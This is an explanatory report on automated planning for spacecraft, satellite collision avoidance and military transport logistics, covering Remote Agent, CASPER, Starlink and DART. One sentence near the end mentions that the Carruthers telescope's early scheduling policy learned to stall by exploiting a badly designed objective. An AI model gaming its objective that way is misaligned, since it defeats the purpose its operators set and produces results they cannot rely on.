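A schedule made on the ground can be out of date before the spacecraft carries it out. This is rarely a problem for the Carruthers telescope, whose team can spend six hours on a new schedule because the stars it observes stay where they are. Other spacecraft have less time. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe had no contact with Earth during the hours it spent photographing asteroids, so ground staff could not step in. A satellite 500 km up with a camera tilted 45 degrees forward passes over a wildfire about 74 seconds after the camera can first photograph it. Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, averaged one collision-avoidance manoeuvre every 76 seconds in the six months to May 2026.

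### From sensing to safe mode

An onboard planner works in a cycle. Suppose a satellite's memory can hold ten images and already contains eight. The plan is to send all eight to the ground at 10:00, take four images of a forest at 10:30 and take two of a volcano at 11:00, but the 10:00 contact fails.

Readings from the satellite's equipment show that it sent no data to the ground, so the software changes its estimate of the spacecraft's memory from empty to holding eight images. The software has to infer some other faults because no sensor measures them directly. For example, if a valve received a command to open and the pressure behind it did not change, the valve is probably stuck. With eight images still in memory, the planner has room for only two more. It repairs the schedule by dropping the forest, which has the lower priority, and keeping the volcano.

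The executive, a program that carries out the plan, then turns each activity into commands. It checks the constraints again just before sending each command, and afterwards checks that the command had the expected effect. If the battery is too low at 11:00, the executive withholds the command and the planner has to repair the schedule again. If a fault threatens the spacecraft, or no acceptable plan remains, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops all non-essential work, keeps its solar panels in sunlight and waits for instructions.

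No person approves a plan made on board before the spacecraft executes it. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, point out that nobody could intervene between planning and execution on Deep Space 1. The software therefore has to catch any mistake that a reviewer on the ground would have caught.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Controllers normally sent the probe detailed lists of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, explains that controllers could instead give Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids in the next week and running the engine 90% of the time. A planner turned the goals into a plan with flexible times, an executive carried it out, and a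 third program diagnosed faults. After a serious fault, the spacecraft would idle in a safe configuration while the planner made a new plan.

The team tested this in flight with simulated faults. In one, the camera appeared to be stuck on. The existing plan required switching it off and could not continue, so the planner produced a new plan in which the camera stayed on.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the Remote Agent team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months of ground testing. Most tests ran on simple simulators. The most realistic test machines could not run faster than real time and other teams needed them too, so the team ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

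Late in the project, the planner began to run out of time before it found a plan. Testers had assumed that the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. NASA had also replaced a six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed most of the slack between activities. The team identified the 25 moments when a replan would change the structure of the plan, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. These exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible start times. The team prepared a procedure for such a failure and went ahead.

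The flight began at 11:04 a.m. on 17 May. The planner's search immediately differed from the one in the ground test because the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets, but the plan was still correct. Nayak and colleagues present this as evidence that the planner could handle late changes. That is fair, but the mismatch between the files also means that the final rehearsal used the wrong data.

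At about 7 a.m. the next day, controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive, running at the same time, were in a deadlock, each waiting for a signal from the other. The code lacked a protection that would have stopped the two parts from interfering with each other. In a typical error of this kind, one part checks for a signal, finds none and prepares to wait, but the signal arrives just before the waiting starts. The first part then waits for a signal it has already missed, while the second waits for a reply.

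The same race condition between the two parts had occurred thousands of times on the ground without causing a deadlock. Repeated testing can easily miss such a rare error. If 3,000 trials produce no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the probability of at least one deadlock in 500 more trials in flight would be 39%. Even this estimate assumes that the timing in flight matches the timing on the ground. Nayak and colleagues concluded that flight software needs formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove properties of a program.

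The fault was in the program that carried out the plan, so checking the plan would not have revealed it. The probe was healthy and parts of Remote Agent were still running, but a missing command revealed the fault. An onboard timer that raised an alarm whenever a planned command was overdue could also have detected it.

Controllers used Remote Agent's low-level commands to collect diagnostic data. They then halted the experiment from the ground at 4:10 p.m., according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*, nine hours after they noticed the problem. This was easy because the designers had included a single command that disabled the whole program. Remote Agent's data helped, but people asked for it, found the cause and decided what to do. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, nevertheless says that Remote Agent "itself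 provided all the clues".

By then the engineers had a fix ready, but the project's managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. They preferred a known bug that seemed unlikely to recur within six hours to new code that might contain another bug. The team designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives, tested it overnight and prepared a procedure in case of a second deadlock. The scenario ran that Friday without a deadlock. Other software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up and completed the rest of the scenario.

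Nayak and colleagues say the experiment achieved all its objectives. Most required the software to demonstrate a function, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure, so a program could meet them all and still deadlock on its first full day. The experiment showed that onboard planning could work, but a few days of flight were not enough to establish how reliable it was.

### CASPER and years of routine use

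Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite launched in 2000, provided evidence from longer use. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how NASA adapted the satellite to run software meant to deliver better scientific data sooner. One program analysed images for events such as eruptions, a planner called CASPER revised the schedule in response, and an executive program carried it out.

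The developers reviewed and tested the planner's model, then built several layers of checks around it. For an instrument that overheats if it stays on too long, for example, the planner schedules a switch-off soon after every switch-on. If the switch-off fails, a rule in the executive measures how long the instrument has been on and sends the command again. If the executive fails too, the satellite's basic flight software cuts the power.

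Layers of checks help most when they fail for different reasons. The developers generated some of the redundant checks automatically, which prevents transcription errors. But checks generated from the same model share its errors, as with the power rules for Carruthers, so a limit that engineers set separately in the flight software is a useful safeguard. Flight tests revealed several anomalies, and the developers took steps to prevent a recurrence.

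The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* dates the start of the software's operation on board to January 2004, and NASA ended the mission in March 2017, so CASPER may have run for up to 13 years. That is much better evidence of reliability than Remote Agent's few days, but it does not show how often CASPER chose the most useful image.

### Choosing a target in 90 seconds

Earth Observing-1 reacted to events in images it had already taken. With dynamic targeting, which JPL tested in orbit in 2025, a satellite looks ahead along its path and selects what to photograph before it gets there.

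*Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the design before the flight. CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite, has only one camera, which it uses both to look ahead and to photograph the target. The satellite tilts the camera 40 to 50 degrees forward and takes a picture. An onboard processor checks the picture for cloud, heat or another feature and chooses a target, and the satellite then turns to take a second picture almost straight down. It has 60 to 90 seconds for the whole sequence.

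Turning takes up much of that time, so the satellite can begin to turn before the analysis is finished. Moving the picture from the camera to the processor was a bigger problem because it could take minutes in normal operations. The team considered transferring only some of the pixels or colour bands, which saves time but could make thin cloud harder to detect. Timing tests before the flight showed that the team still had considerable work to do to meet the deadline.

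Each image uses energy, so the satellite must also decide whether a target is worth imaging. Most of the existing methods compared in *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) are greedy, meaning they take the most valuable target currently in view. If the battery can support only one more image and the best target in view is worth 3, a greedy method will take it and miss a target worth 10 just out of view. Dynamic programming, another method in the comparison, would wait for the better target, but it uses information about the satellite's entire path, including parts the satellite cannot yet see, so it is more useful as a benchmark than as an onboard planner. Later JPL work, *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026), adds data from satellites in much higher orbits, which can see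 further along the path.

*Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports that, by July 2025, CogniSAT-6 had demonstrated dynamic targeting in orbit to avoid cloud. This shows that the satellite could complete the sequence, but not how often it met the deadline, how many clear images it gained or how many good targets it wrongly rejected. The demonstration also did not cover finding fires, eruptions or storms, which is harder because the software has to recognise something rare.

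Chien and colleagues note that the Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 already avoided cloud in routine operations, using a separate camera to look ahead. CogniSAT-6 introduced a way to do this with a single camera, which has to turn between pictures. Many satellites cannot turn quickly enough, which limits where operators could use the method.

### How Starlink satellites avoid collisions

A missed photograph costs a little data, but a collision can destroy two satellites and scatter debris that endangers others. Whether a satellite should move depends on how close another object will pass and how accurately anyone can predict this. Let $R$ be the combined radius of the two objects, $d$ the predicted distance between them at their closest, and $\sigma$ the uncertainty of that prediction in each direction. If $R$ is much smaller than $\sigma$, a common approximation for the probability of collision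 is

$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

With $R = 10$ metres, $d = 400$ metres and $\sigma = 100$ metres, $P$ is about 1.7 in a million. SpaceX (2026), in its latest half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission, gives the industry's usual threshold for a manoeuvre as 1 in 10,000, at which the satellite would stay on course. A Starlink satellite would move, because SpaceX's threshold is 3 in 10 million.

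The quality of the tracking data can matter as much as the distance. If $\sigma$ were 1,000 metres, $P$ would rise to 46 in a million at the same predicted distance. A low threshold therefore makes satellites avoid many objects that are merely hard to track. Understating the uncertainty is more dangerous. If another operator claimed 50 metres when the true figure was 100, the calculated probability would be practically zero and neither satellite would move. SpaceX complains that some operators provide data with unrealistically small uncertainties.

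The number of manoeuvres has quadrupled in 18 months. The first two figures below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), the third from Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026), and the last from SpaceX's report.

| Six months to | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
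| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

These numbers are a poor measure of how much more dangerous orbit has become. De Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered its threshold around the time of the largest jump. The network has also grown. In the latest period, the annual rate was about 36 manoeuvres per first-generation satellite and about 46 per second-generation satellite. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809 manoeuvres, or ten a day.

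Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, so a million manoeuvres leave a risk that SpaceX cannot ignore. His figure is probably too high, since a remaining risk of one in a million would exceed SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million and call for another manoeuvre. If every manoeuvre in the past year had left a risk equal to that threshold, the total would be about 0.11 expected collisions. The real figure for these manoeuvres is likely to be lower, although close approaches that never reached the threshold add some risk. Lewis is still right that small risks add up, and this becomes more important as networks grow.

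### When both satellites can move

Two satellites that both try to avoid a collision can move into each other's new path, so their operators need to know which satellite will move. In most cases Starlink moves. When another satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits on its way up or down, SpaceX usually divides responsibility by time, with the other operator responsible well before the closest approach and SpaceX responsible nearer to it.

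For example, an agreement might give the other operator until 12 hours before an encounter to reduce the risk. If the engine on that operator's satellite fails, or its manoeuvre does not reduce the risk enough, the Starlink satellite can still move. With such an agreement, the two operators do not have to negotiate each encounter. SpaceX says it coordinated with others hundreds of times in the six months, and that other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times outside such agreements.

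This arrangement works only if operators share where their satellites are going. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites this year, and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths. In six months, SpaceX counted 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. These are SpaceX's own figures, and operators do not always agree on what was announced. TechRider.ro's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* describes one case in which SpaceX blamed an unannounced manoeuvre by a spacecraft belonging to the Japanese company Astroscale, which replied that it had given notice.

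SpaceX also reports 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. Twelve involved inconsistent radar tracking, and five involved newly launched satellites that had not yet been properly tracked. Two were due to poor or missing data from another operator. In the other three, an outage at Space-Track.org, the US military's site for sharing orbital data, delayed a warning until it was too late.

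That is about one case for every 9,400 manoeuvres, which is a good record if the count is complete, but it cannot include close approaches that nobody detected. SpaceX says all 22 cases began with late or inaccurate information from outside the satellite. The decision to move is made on board but still relies on radar and computers on the ground. SpaceX's satellites can also detect some nearby objects themselves, though the company says this cannot replace advance notice.

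### Which missions could manage without an onboard planner?

Earth Observing-1 did not depend on CASPER by the test used here. Ground staff had chosen its images for about three years before the software took over, so the mission had a fallback that staff knew well. Without CASPER, the spacecraft would have responded to eruptions more slowly and photographed more cloud, but could still have done its normal work.

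Nobody on the ground could do dynamic targeting by hand in 90 seconds. Without it, CogniSAT-6 can still photograph whatever lies below, as most satellites do. A mission designed only to catch short-lived events would lose more without it. Chien and colleagues mention SMICES, a proposed radar that would search for rare ice storms. If its planner failed, the radar could keep taking measurements but would miss many of those storms.

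Starlink's dependence is stronger, although the number of manoeuvres alone does not prove it. At ten minutes each, 1,138 manoeuvres a day would take 190 staff hours, or 24 people working eight-hour shifts, which SpaceX could afford. But those people would also have to examine the close approaches that turned out not to need a manoeuvre and check each new path against every other nearby object. When another satellite moves without warning, they might have only a few hours to respond.

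In an emergency, SpaceX could raise its threshold to the usual 1 in 10,000. This would reduce the workload but mean accepting a risk more than 300 times higher before a satellite moved. SpaceX could also run the calculations on the ground, where the warnings come from, and send up the commands. That would still require automation, and any delay in sending the commands would matter most when a warning arrived late. SpaceX's report does not describe a rehearsal of either fallback. Starlink therefore appears to depend on automated collision avoidance, but the reason to run it on board is to save time when warnings come late.

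## Planning military transport and supply

Military transport staff have to move thousands of loads that depend on one another, whereas a collision-avoidance planner usually has to move one satellite. For example, tanks are of little use if they arrive a week before their fuel trucks.

### From a unit's needs to a deployment list

Planners start from the date a commander needs a unit and work backwards. Suppose an engineer battalion has 1,800 short tons (about 1,630 tonnes) of vehicles and must be at a base by day 20 of a deployment. The last road leg takes one day, unloading the ship takes two, the voyage takes 14, loading takes two, and the rail journey to the home port takes one. These stages total 20 days, so the vehicles must leave on day 0, with no slack for delays.

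The battalion's 300 soldiers can fly, and ideally they land as the ship docks. If they land earlier, they need food and beds for nothing, and if they land later, the vehicles have no drivers. The battalion therefore needs two lines in the plan:

| Load | Leaves home | Route | Reaches port or airfield | Needed at base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 short tons of vehicles | Day 0 | Rail, ship, road | Day 17 | Day 20 |
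| 300 soldiers | Day 16 | Air, road | Day 17 | Day 20 |

A time-phased deployment list, which US forces call time-phased force and deployment data, combines thousands of such lines. The US Department of Defense's transportation regulation gives the job of turning the list into flights to US Transportation Command, which runs long-distance transport for all the services. Transportation Command works with the other commands to make sure the list is validated in advance. It then schedules aircraft between the airfields, tells each unit which flights it has, and publishes changes.

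Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, airlift planners should consider crew limits, overflight restrictions and chemical or nuclear hazards as well as the aircraft. If a country refuses overflight, software can remove every route across it before the search begins, as Hong Kong's stand planner does with stands that are too small.

### What one airfield can handle

An airfield's daily capacity often limits the whole plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Mobility Planning Factors* (2018) gives this formula:

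$$T = \frac{M \times P \times H}{G} \times 0.85.$$

Here $M$ is the number of aircraft the airfield can handle at once, $P$ the average load, $H$ the opening hours and $G$ the hours each aircraft spends on the ground. The factor of 0.85 allows for queuing. $M$ is the lowest of several limits, including parking, fuel and ground crews, so an airfield with ten parking places but loading equipment for only four aircraft has an $M$ of 4.

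If an airfield operates 24 hours a day and handles four aircraft at a time, each carrying 45 short tons and spending three hours on the ground, $T$ is 1,224 short tons a day, or about 1,110 tonnes. If a broken cargo loader extends the ground time to four hours, $T$ falls by a quarter to 918 short tons, a loss of nearly seven aircraft loads a day, even though the number of parking places is unchanged.

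The pamphlet's table of airfield capacities lists 1,130 short tons for four parking places. A note gives the assumed ground time as 2 hours 45 minutes, but the formula would then produce 1,335 short tons. The printed figure matches a ground time of 3 hours 15 minutes. The table also assumes 45 short tons per aircraft, while the payload table lists a planning load of 65 for a C-17, the Air Force's main long-range transport. Using 65 short tons and 2 hours 45 minutes raises the capacity to 1,929. The 2018 edition revised both payloads and ground times, so the capacity table probably still contains older values. Two programs using inputs from the same pamphlet could therefore calculate capacities for the same airfield that differ by 71%.

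The Air Force describes these numbers as gross estimates for early planning. RAND's *Understanding Airfield Capacity for Airlift Operations* recommends that planners estimate parking limits and ground times for each airfield and type of mission instead of using standard values. Errors in the standard values affect every aircraft on a route. RAND's *Analyzing the Effects of Airfield Resources on Airlift Capacity* reports that shortages at refuelling stops along the way would reduce deliveries by roughly 20%. That estimate dates from the 1990s and is a poor guide to today's airfields, but the same study found that moving existing equipment between stops could recover a significant part of the loss.

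### Fifteen aircraft to Kathmandu

The pamphlet works through an earthquake relief mission in which 15 C-17s carry 800 short tons from New York State to Kathmandu. At 45 short tons each, that takes 18 flights. A round trip involves 40.4 hours of flying, and each aircraft can fly an average of 12.5 hours a day, so the fleet delivers

$$\frac{45 \times 15 \times 12.5}{40.4} \approx 209$$

short tons a day and finishes in 3.8 days. Kathmandu can unload only one large aircraft at a time, but even so it can handle 282 short tons a day. The fleet is the limit, and a second unloading crew would not speed up the delivery.

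If aircraft spend more than about 4 hours 24 minutes on the ground, the airfield becomes the limit because it can then handle less than the fleet can bring. If Kathmandu were open only for ten hours of daylight, it could accept 118 short tons a day, and the delivery would take nearly a week. A planner has to recalculate which resource is scarce whenever an input changes, and adding aircraft helps only while aircraft are the scarce resource.

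The pamphlet also has a formula for spare aircraft, but it gives too few. It multiplies the number required by one plus the share of the fleet that is out of service. If a mission needs 15 working aircraft and 70% of the fleet can fly, the formula gives 19.5, which rounds up to 20. Only 14 of those 20 would be able to fly. The correct calculation is $15/0.7$, which rounds up to 22. The error is small when most aircraft are serviceable, but the Mitchell Institute (2025), a think tank that campaigns for air power, says low serviceability is one reason US airlift could not support a war against an equal opponent.

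Refuelling in the air can remove some stops, but then tankers become the scarce resource. In the pamphlet's example, six F-15C fighters flying 3,500 nautical miles need about 380,000 pounds of extra fuel. A KC-135 tanker on that route can transfer nearly 72,000 pounds, so the fighters need six tankers. The pamphlet's quick-reference table gives three tankers for 3,000 nautical miles and five for 4,000, with a warning that these figures show only the order of magnitude. A tanker that supports fighters is unavailable to cargo aircraft.

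### Testing the list and losing a port

A plan can be impossible to carry out even if its total load is within capacity. Suppose the following loads must pass through the airfield that handles 1,224 short tons a day.

| Load | Short tons | Earliest day | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield staff and loaders | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| Infantry | 2,400 | 1 | 3 |
| Engineers | 1,200 | 2 | 5 |
| Field hospital | 1,500 | 4 | 5 |

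The total is 5,700 and the five-day capacity is 6,120. But if the hospital cannot arrive until day 5, all 1,500 short tons have to land on a day that can take only 1,224. The total has not changed, yet the plan is no longer feasible. For a single airfield, if loads can be split between days, the full test is

$$\sum_{i:\; e_i \ge a,\; l_i \le b} w_i \;\le\; T\,(b-a+1) \quad \text{for all } a \le b,$$

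where load $i$ weighs $w_i$, cannot arrive before day $e_i$ and must arrive by day $l_i$. For every run of days from $a$ to $b$, the planner adds up the loads that must arrive within it and compares them with the capacity. The original list passes, but if ground time rises to four hours, it fails by day 3 and leaves 1,110 short tons undelivered after day 5.

In real plans, many airfields share aircraft, crews and fuel, so planners need a larger model. *Optimization Modeling for Airlift Mobility* (Morton, 1996) describes a model that finds the most cargo and passengers that a given fleet can deliver on time over a given network. A similar model can minimise $\sum_i p_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the undelivered amount of load $i$ and $p_i$ is the load's priority. When a plan is impossible, staff can then see which units would be late and by how much, and test whether another airfield or ten more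 aircraft would help.

Suppose a ship carrying 6,000 short tons of a supply battalion's trucks is due at port P on day 20, and the base needs the trucks by day 24. Mines then close the port. Port Q is two days further by sea, and the road from there can carry 1,500 short tons a day to the base, starting on day 24. If everything went through Q, 1,500 short tons would arrive on time and the other 4,500 would be one to three days late.

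If the news arrives before the ship has loaded, aircraft could carry those 4,500 short tons instead. The airfield already receives 800 short tons a day for other units and has room for another 424, so the 100 C-17 loads could arrive in 11 days. Over the same distance as in the Kathmandu example, this would occupy about 30 aircraft, twice the fleet in that example. An officer would have to decide whether avoiding a three-day delay justifies diverting them from other users.

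If the news arrives on day 15, the trucks are at sea and the flights are no longer an option. Software that still records the trucks at the home port might recommend the flights anyway. Before repairing the schedule, the planner needs data on where each load is, what has already left and which bookings can still change. It also has to check every other unit that was going through P, because they may all switch to Q and exceed the capacity of its road.

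### DART and the claim that it repaid DARPA

In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped staff quickly test whether the available transport could carry out a deployment plan. According to *DART* (Hedberg, 2002), a team led by Kral at the technology company BBN compressed an 18-month project into ten weeks. Kral installed the software at US Transportation Command and US European Command about halfway through Desert Shield, the six-month build-up before the fighting. That timing suggests early November 1990, although another account puts the installation at the start of the fighting in January 1991. Either way, the first wave of troops had already moved without DART.

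DART is best known for the claim that it repaid 30 years of spending on AI research by DARPA, the US military's research agency (called ARPA for part of that time). The U.S. Department of Commerce's 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* contains an early version of the claim. It says that DART scheduled the movement of people and supplies from Europe to Saudi Arabia and "reportedly" more than offset everything ARPA had spent on AI, but it gives no calculation.

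Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites that assessment but omits "reportedly" and broadens the claim, saying that DART repaid the whole US government's spending on AI research. He was introducing a volume of papers from the programme that had produced DART. Hedberg repeats the narrower claim, says the payback took a few months, and attributes the claim to Victor Reis, then DARPA's director.

In an oral history that DARPA recorded (2007), Reis doesn't mention DART when he describes the agency's work in the Gulf War or when he is asked what he was proudest of. His Gulf War examples include a device to stop US forces firing on their own vehicles, which took ten days from request to delivery, and the work he was proudest of includes simulation and high-performance computing. These answers don't support the claim, but he was speaking 16 years later, so the omission doesn't disprove it.

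The claimed savings are also hard to account for. The Commerce Department puts the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994. Thirty years at that rate would be $3.75 billion, which is surely too high for ARPA alone, because earlier budgets were smaller and other defence agencies paid for some of the research. Even if the true figure was $1 billion, DART would have had to save $10 million a day for 100 days. Savings that large should have shown up as cancelled charter flights or avoided ship hires, but none of these accounts lists any. The war's supply system was also far from lean. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sense-and-Respond Logistics* says the system built up "mountains of supplies" so that troops would not run out.

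DART was probably useful, since both headquarters used it for the rest of Desert Shield. Its main benefit may have been saving time, because staff who can test a plan in hours can consider more plans before the ships leave. Putting a dollar value on this requires an estimate of what would have happened with slower planning, and nobody seems to have published one.

### O-Plan and planning by refinement

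DART was the first demonstrator in a research programme run by ARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Tate reports that the programme committed about $66 million between 1989 and 1998. The University of Edinburgh developed O-Plan, a more general planner from the same research community. Drabble's *Application of O-Plan to Logistics Planning* draws on the programme's papers.

O-Plan works by refinement, which means breaking broad tasks into smaller ones. Suppose the task is to evacuate 200 people from an island. The planner divides it into collecting people from three towns and flying them out, then divides the collection into truck journeys. If two journeys need the same truck, it schedules one after the other or looks for another truck. Because it starts with the broad steps, it can detect that the island has no usable airfield before it plans truck routes. People can also follow the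 result more easily than a flat list of several hundred actions, because each journey belongs to a larger task.

The University of Edinburgh lists logistics, evacuations and crisis response among O-Plan's applications, along with house building, satellite control and writing scripts for computer administrators. This range is good evidence that the method is general. But the list includes no military users, dates of service or measured results, so O-Plan is best regarded as research that influenced the field.

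### Routine tools, a rollout and a benchmark

Planning instructions are better evidence that software is in routine use than a contract award is. The Air Force's 2018 pamphlet tells planners to check runway and pavement limits in a database called the Global Decision Support System. It also tells them to enter cargo sizes and weights into the Integrated Computerized Deployment System, which produces an accurate load plan.

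Aircraft need a load plan because cargo within the weight limit can still unbalance them. The centre of gravity of loads $w_i$ at positions $x_i$ is $\sum w_i x_i / \sum w_i$. Suppose loads of 20, 15 and 10 short tons stand 6, 12 and 18 metres from the front of the hold. Their centre of gravity is at 10.7 metres. Swapping the heaviest and lightest loads moves it to 13.3 metres, which is too far back if the limit is 12 metres. According to the Commerce Department, an earlier load-planning program cut the time needed to prepare and change loads from about a week to an hour.

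The Air Force is also introducing Automated Master Storage Planning (A-MSP), which decides where to store conventional bombs and missiles. Some types must be stored apart and others together, and crews must be able to reach urgent items quickly. Explosives rules commonly make the safe distance proportional to the cube root of the explosive weight, so eight times as much explosive needs twice the distance. Specialists used to check the manuals and draw layouts on graph paper. A-MSP is built around a constraint solver, which suits a problem with many fixed rules.

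Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the developer, Virtualitics, tested A-MSP under a small-business research contract and that the Air Force is now rolling it out across Global Strike Command. Virtualitics had won a follow-on contract worth $893,000 the year before, then a one-year renewal whose value it did not disclose. The company claims that A-MSP has saved more than 50,000 hours of work and reduces planning from weeks to minutes. If a layout used to take one person two weeks, 50,000 hours would be about 625 layouts, or about 125 if it took a team of five. Either could be right for a large command, but the company does not say how many layouts it counted or how long staff still spend checking them.

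Language models could help earlier in the process, when staff work out what a mission requires. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models packets of military documents about ten invented crises and asked for a brief setting out the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements that military planners had written. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. The 16 models in the main test met 58% of requirements when a document stated the answer and 33% when they had to infer it. About 60% of failures were omissions.

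Omissions at this stage are dangerous because the finished brief still looks correct. If a brief leaves out the need to guard a port, the deployment list may contain no guards, and a transport planner can then produce a feasible schedule for the wrong force. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test transport scheduling. Their benchmark is a reason to have experienced staff check for missing requirements, but it included no briefs written by human staff, so it does not show whether a model would leave out more than an officer would. Three of the four researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the military.

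### Planning against an enemy

An enemy who can predict which port a shipment will use can mine that port. Suppose the journey takes four days through port P and six through port Q, and the enemy has enough mines for only one port, where they would add ten days. A planner that minimises travel time without accounting for the enemy will always choose P, so the enemy mines P and the journey takes 14 days. If the planner chooses between the ports at random with equal probability, the expected journey is ten days whichever port the enemy mines. Sending half the cargo through each port gives the same average and ensures that half of it avoids the mines.

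Transport staff may dislike the split, because in peacetime it takes a day longer on average and needs two sets of port workers. But a planner that measures only peacetime efficiency will keep removing the spare routes that a force needs in war.

An enemy can also attack the data. A false report that P is closed could send every ship to Q, where the road cannot carry all the cargo. A planner can reduce this risk by requiring a second source, such as a satellite image or a call to the harbour master, before it moves a large share of the cargo. The check takes time, so it makes more sense for a port that serves 50 ships than for one that serves two. Staff can also test a plan by asking how much would go wrong if a single report were false.

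When communications are damaged, headquarters and the units may work from different versions of the plan. A-MSP lets crews download a layout to a tablet because some storage sites have poor internet connections. Crews can then keep working offline, but the downloaded layout will not include deliveries entered later. A version number and an expiry time on every plan would help. So would an agreed rule for when contact is lost, such as continuing with the last confirmed schedule for 24 hours and then sending only fuel, food and medical supplies.

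All of this is harder to assess from outside because the real lists, routes and failures are often classified, while the contractors' claims are public. MA-Bench avoids this problem by using invented crises, so it cannot measure how well a planner handles a real headquarters' records. Auditors with security clearance could publish figures that do not reveal routes, such as the share of loads that arrived by their required date and how often staff had to rebuild a schedule by hand.

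### How long could transport staff manage by hand?

The Kathmandu mission can be planned without an automated planner, because the schedule for its eighteen flights fits on one sheet of paper and the pamphlet's formulas need only a calculator.

In a major deployment, however, if a list had 10,000 lines and each took five minutes, checking them all once would take about 830 staff hours, or 70 people working a 12-hour shift. A large headquarters could probably find that many people once. If a port closure then affected 2,000 lines and ships needed new orders within six hours, 28 people would have to work simultaneously on lines that compete for the same aircraft and roads, and they could easily assign one aircraft to two units. US Transportation Command therefore probably depends on software to keep its lists consistent and test them in time. Whether it also depends on software to choose routes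 is less clear, because the published duties do not show how much of that work people do.

In the Gulf War, the first wave of Desert Shield moved before DART existed, so a force can manage without a particular planning tool. Munitions teams could also manage without A-MSP for now, because they planned on paper until recently and usually had weeks to do it. As those specialists retire, fewer people will be able to plan this way unless new teams practise it.

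Large stocks are also a fallback if automated planning fails. A force with 30 days of food and ammunition near the front can manage for a week with a crude schedule, but one with three days' worth needs a working planner or a rehearsed replacement almost at once.

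## How schedules fail: bad data, missing rules and too little time

A planner that keeps producing schedules nobody can carry out may do more harm than one that stops working, because the failure is harder to notice. The fault is often not in the planner's search. Unworkable schedules have five common causes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or late data | The record lists 200 tins, but the shelf holds 20 | Count the stock |
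| A rule missing from the model | The planner parks an aircraft where a digger blocks the way | Add the rule |
| An objective that rewards the wrong result | Gates chosen for short taxi times give passengers long walks | Change the objective |
| Disruption faster than repair | 40 crews an hour lose their flights, and staff can reassign 30 | Repair faster or run fewer flights |
| Changes that people cannot follow | A bus driver gets three stand numbers for one aircraft in ten minutes | Fix part of the plan in advance |

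A better solver helps most when disruptions arrive faster than the schedule can be repaired. If the data is wrong or a rule is missing, it may make things worse, because it packs aircraft more tightly around the wrong times and leaves less slack to absorb the error. It can also exploit a bad objective more thoroughly, as the Carruthers telescope's early policy did when it learned to stall.

Slow repair causes two problems. One is the backlog. If 40 crews an hour need new flights and staff can reassign 30, then 100 crews are waiting after ten hours. Even if the disruption then falls to ten crews an hour, clearing the backlog takes another five hours. The other problem is that the situation changes while the planner is working. If changes that spoil the new schedule arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and repair takes $T$ hours, the probability that the schedule is still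 usable when it is ready is

$$P = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

With four such changes an hour and a half-hour repair, $P$ is only 14%. Cutting the repair to five minutes raises it to 72%.

### How one late flight delays six others

A delay spreads through whatever flights share. Let $D_j$ be the delay of flight $j$, and let $i$ be any earlier flight that supplies its aircraft, crew or stand. If the timetable allows $s_{ij}$ minutes of slack between them, then

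$$D_j = \max\left(0,\ \max_i\,(D_i - s_{ij})\right).$$

Suppose a flight arrives 60 minutes late and every connection has 20 minutes of slack. If the aircraft and crew stay together, the next flight is 40 minutes late, the one after that is 20 minutes late, and the third is on time. The delays total 120 minutes across three flights. But if the crew changes to another aircraft after every flight, the late arrival delays two flights by 40 minutes each, and those delay four more by 20 minutes each. The total is then 220 minutes across seven flights.

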